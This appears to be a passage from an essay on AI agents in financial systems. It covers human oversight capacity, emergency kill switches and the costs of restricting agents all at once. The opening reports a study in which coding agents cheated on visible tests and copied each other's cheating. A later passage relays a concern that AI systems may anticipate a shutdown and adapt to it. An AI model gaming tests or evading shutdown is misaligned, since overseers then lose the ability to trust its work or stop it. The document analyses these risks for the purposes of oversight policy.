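Vaid did not test whether pausing the agents, requiring human approval or removing the cheat from the record would stop the spread. Most experiments began with a planted cheat, so they can't show how often a first cheat would occur in a working system or how many alarms would be false. All the tasks were programming problems, so agents that lend or trade may not copy each other in the same way.

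The first instance of cheating is also a late warning, because the behaviour has already begun. One cause was visible earlier, in the agents' instructions. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team members whose instructions left this out and whose record was empty. Operators could check for such wording before they start the agents, without needing a forecast.

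### Restricting every agent at once

If many companies restrict their agents in response to the same alarm, the restrictions can themselves cause harm. Suppose a payments company's agent handles a million payments a day, and each takes an employee one minute to check. Twenty-five trained employees could check 12,000 in an eight-hour day. That would be enough if only the riskiest 1 percent needed approval, but if every payment did, about 988,000 would still be waiting at the end of the first day. If several banks began requiring approval for every payment on the same morning, people whose wages were held up at one bank might miss rent payments at another.

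Markets can lose liquidity too. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, sees the agents themselves as a threat to liquidity. Turning them off could cause the same problem. Suppose ten firms will each buy $10 million of a bond for every 1 percent that its price falls. A sale of $60 million then lowers the price by 0.6 percent. If seven of the firms switch off their trading agents, the same sale lowers it by 2 percent.

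This complicates proposals for an emergency stop. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wants an AI "kill switch" (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Danielsson objects that financial firms may depend on AI to function, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents, and that AI systems may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. Stopping only new trades or unusually large payments would be less disruptive but would leave more of the agents' activity running.

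Human capacity may shrink as AI takes over more work. Danielsson warns that automation can remove junior jobs in risk management and operations, which gradually weakens firms' ability to oversee AI. A lender might still employ enough credit officers, but those who haven't assessed a borrower for three years would probably be slower and make more mistakes. The lender could keep them in practice by sending them randomly selected cases every day. At ten minutes each, 40 cases would occupy one officer for most of a working day.

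A crisis also leaves experienced people with less time. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point about a cyberattack during a financial crisis, when officials and firms are already fully occupied. If agents were restricted at that point, the same people might have to take over the agents' work while also dealing with the markets.

Breeden suggests several kinds of backup against cyberattacks that could also help here. Important firms might need completely separate systems to switch to, or one bank might take over another's basic services, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has allowed since 2022. But a backup that uses the same AI model could fail in the same way, and if every bank restricts its agents at once, banks may have no staff to spare for each other.
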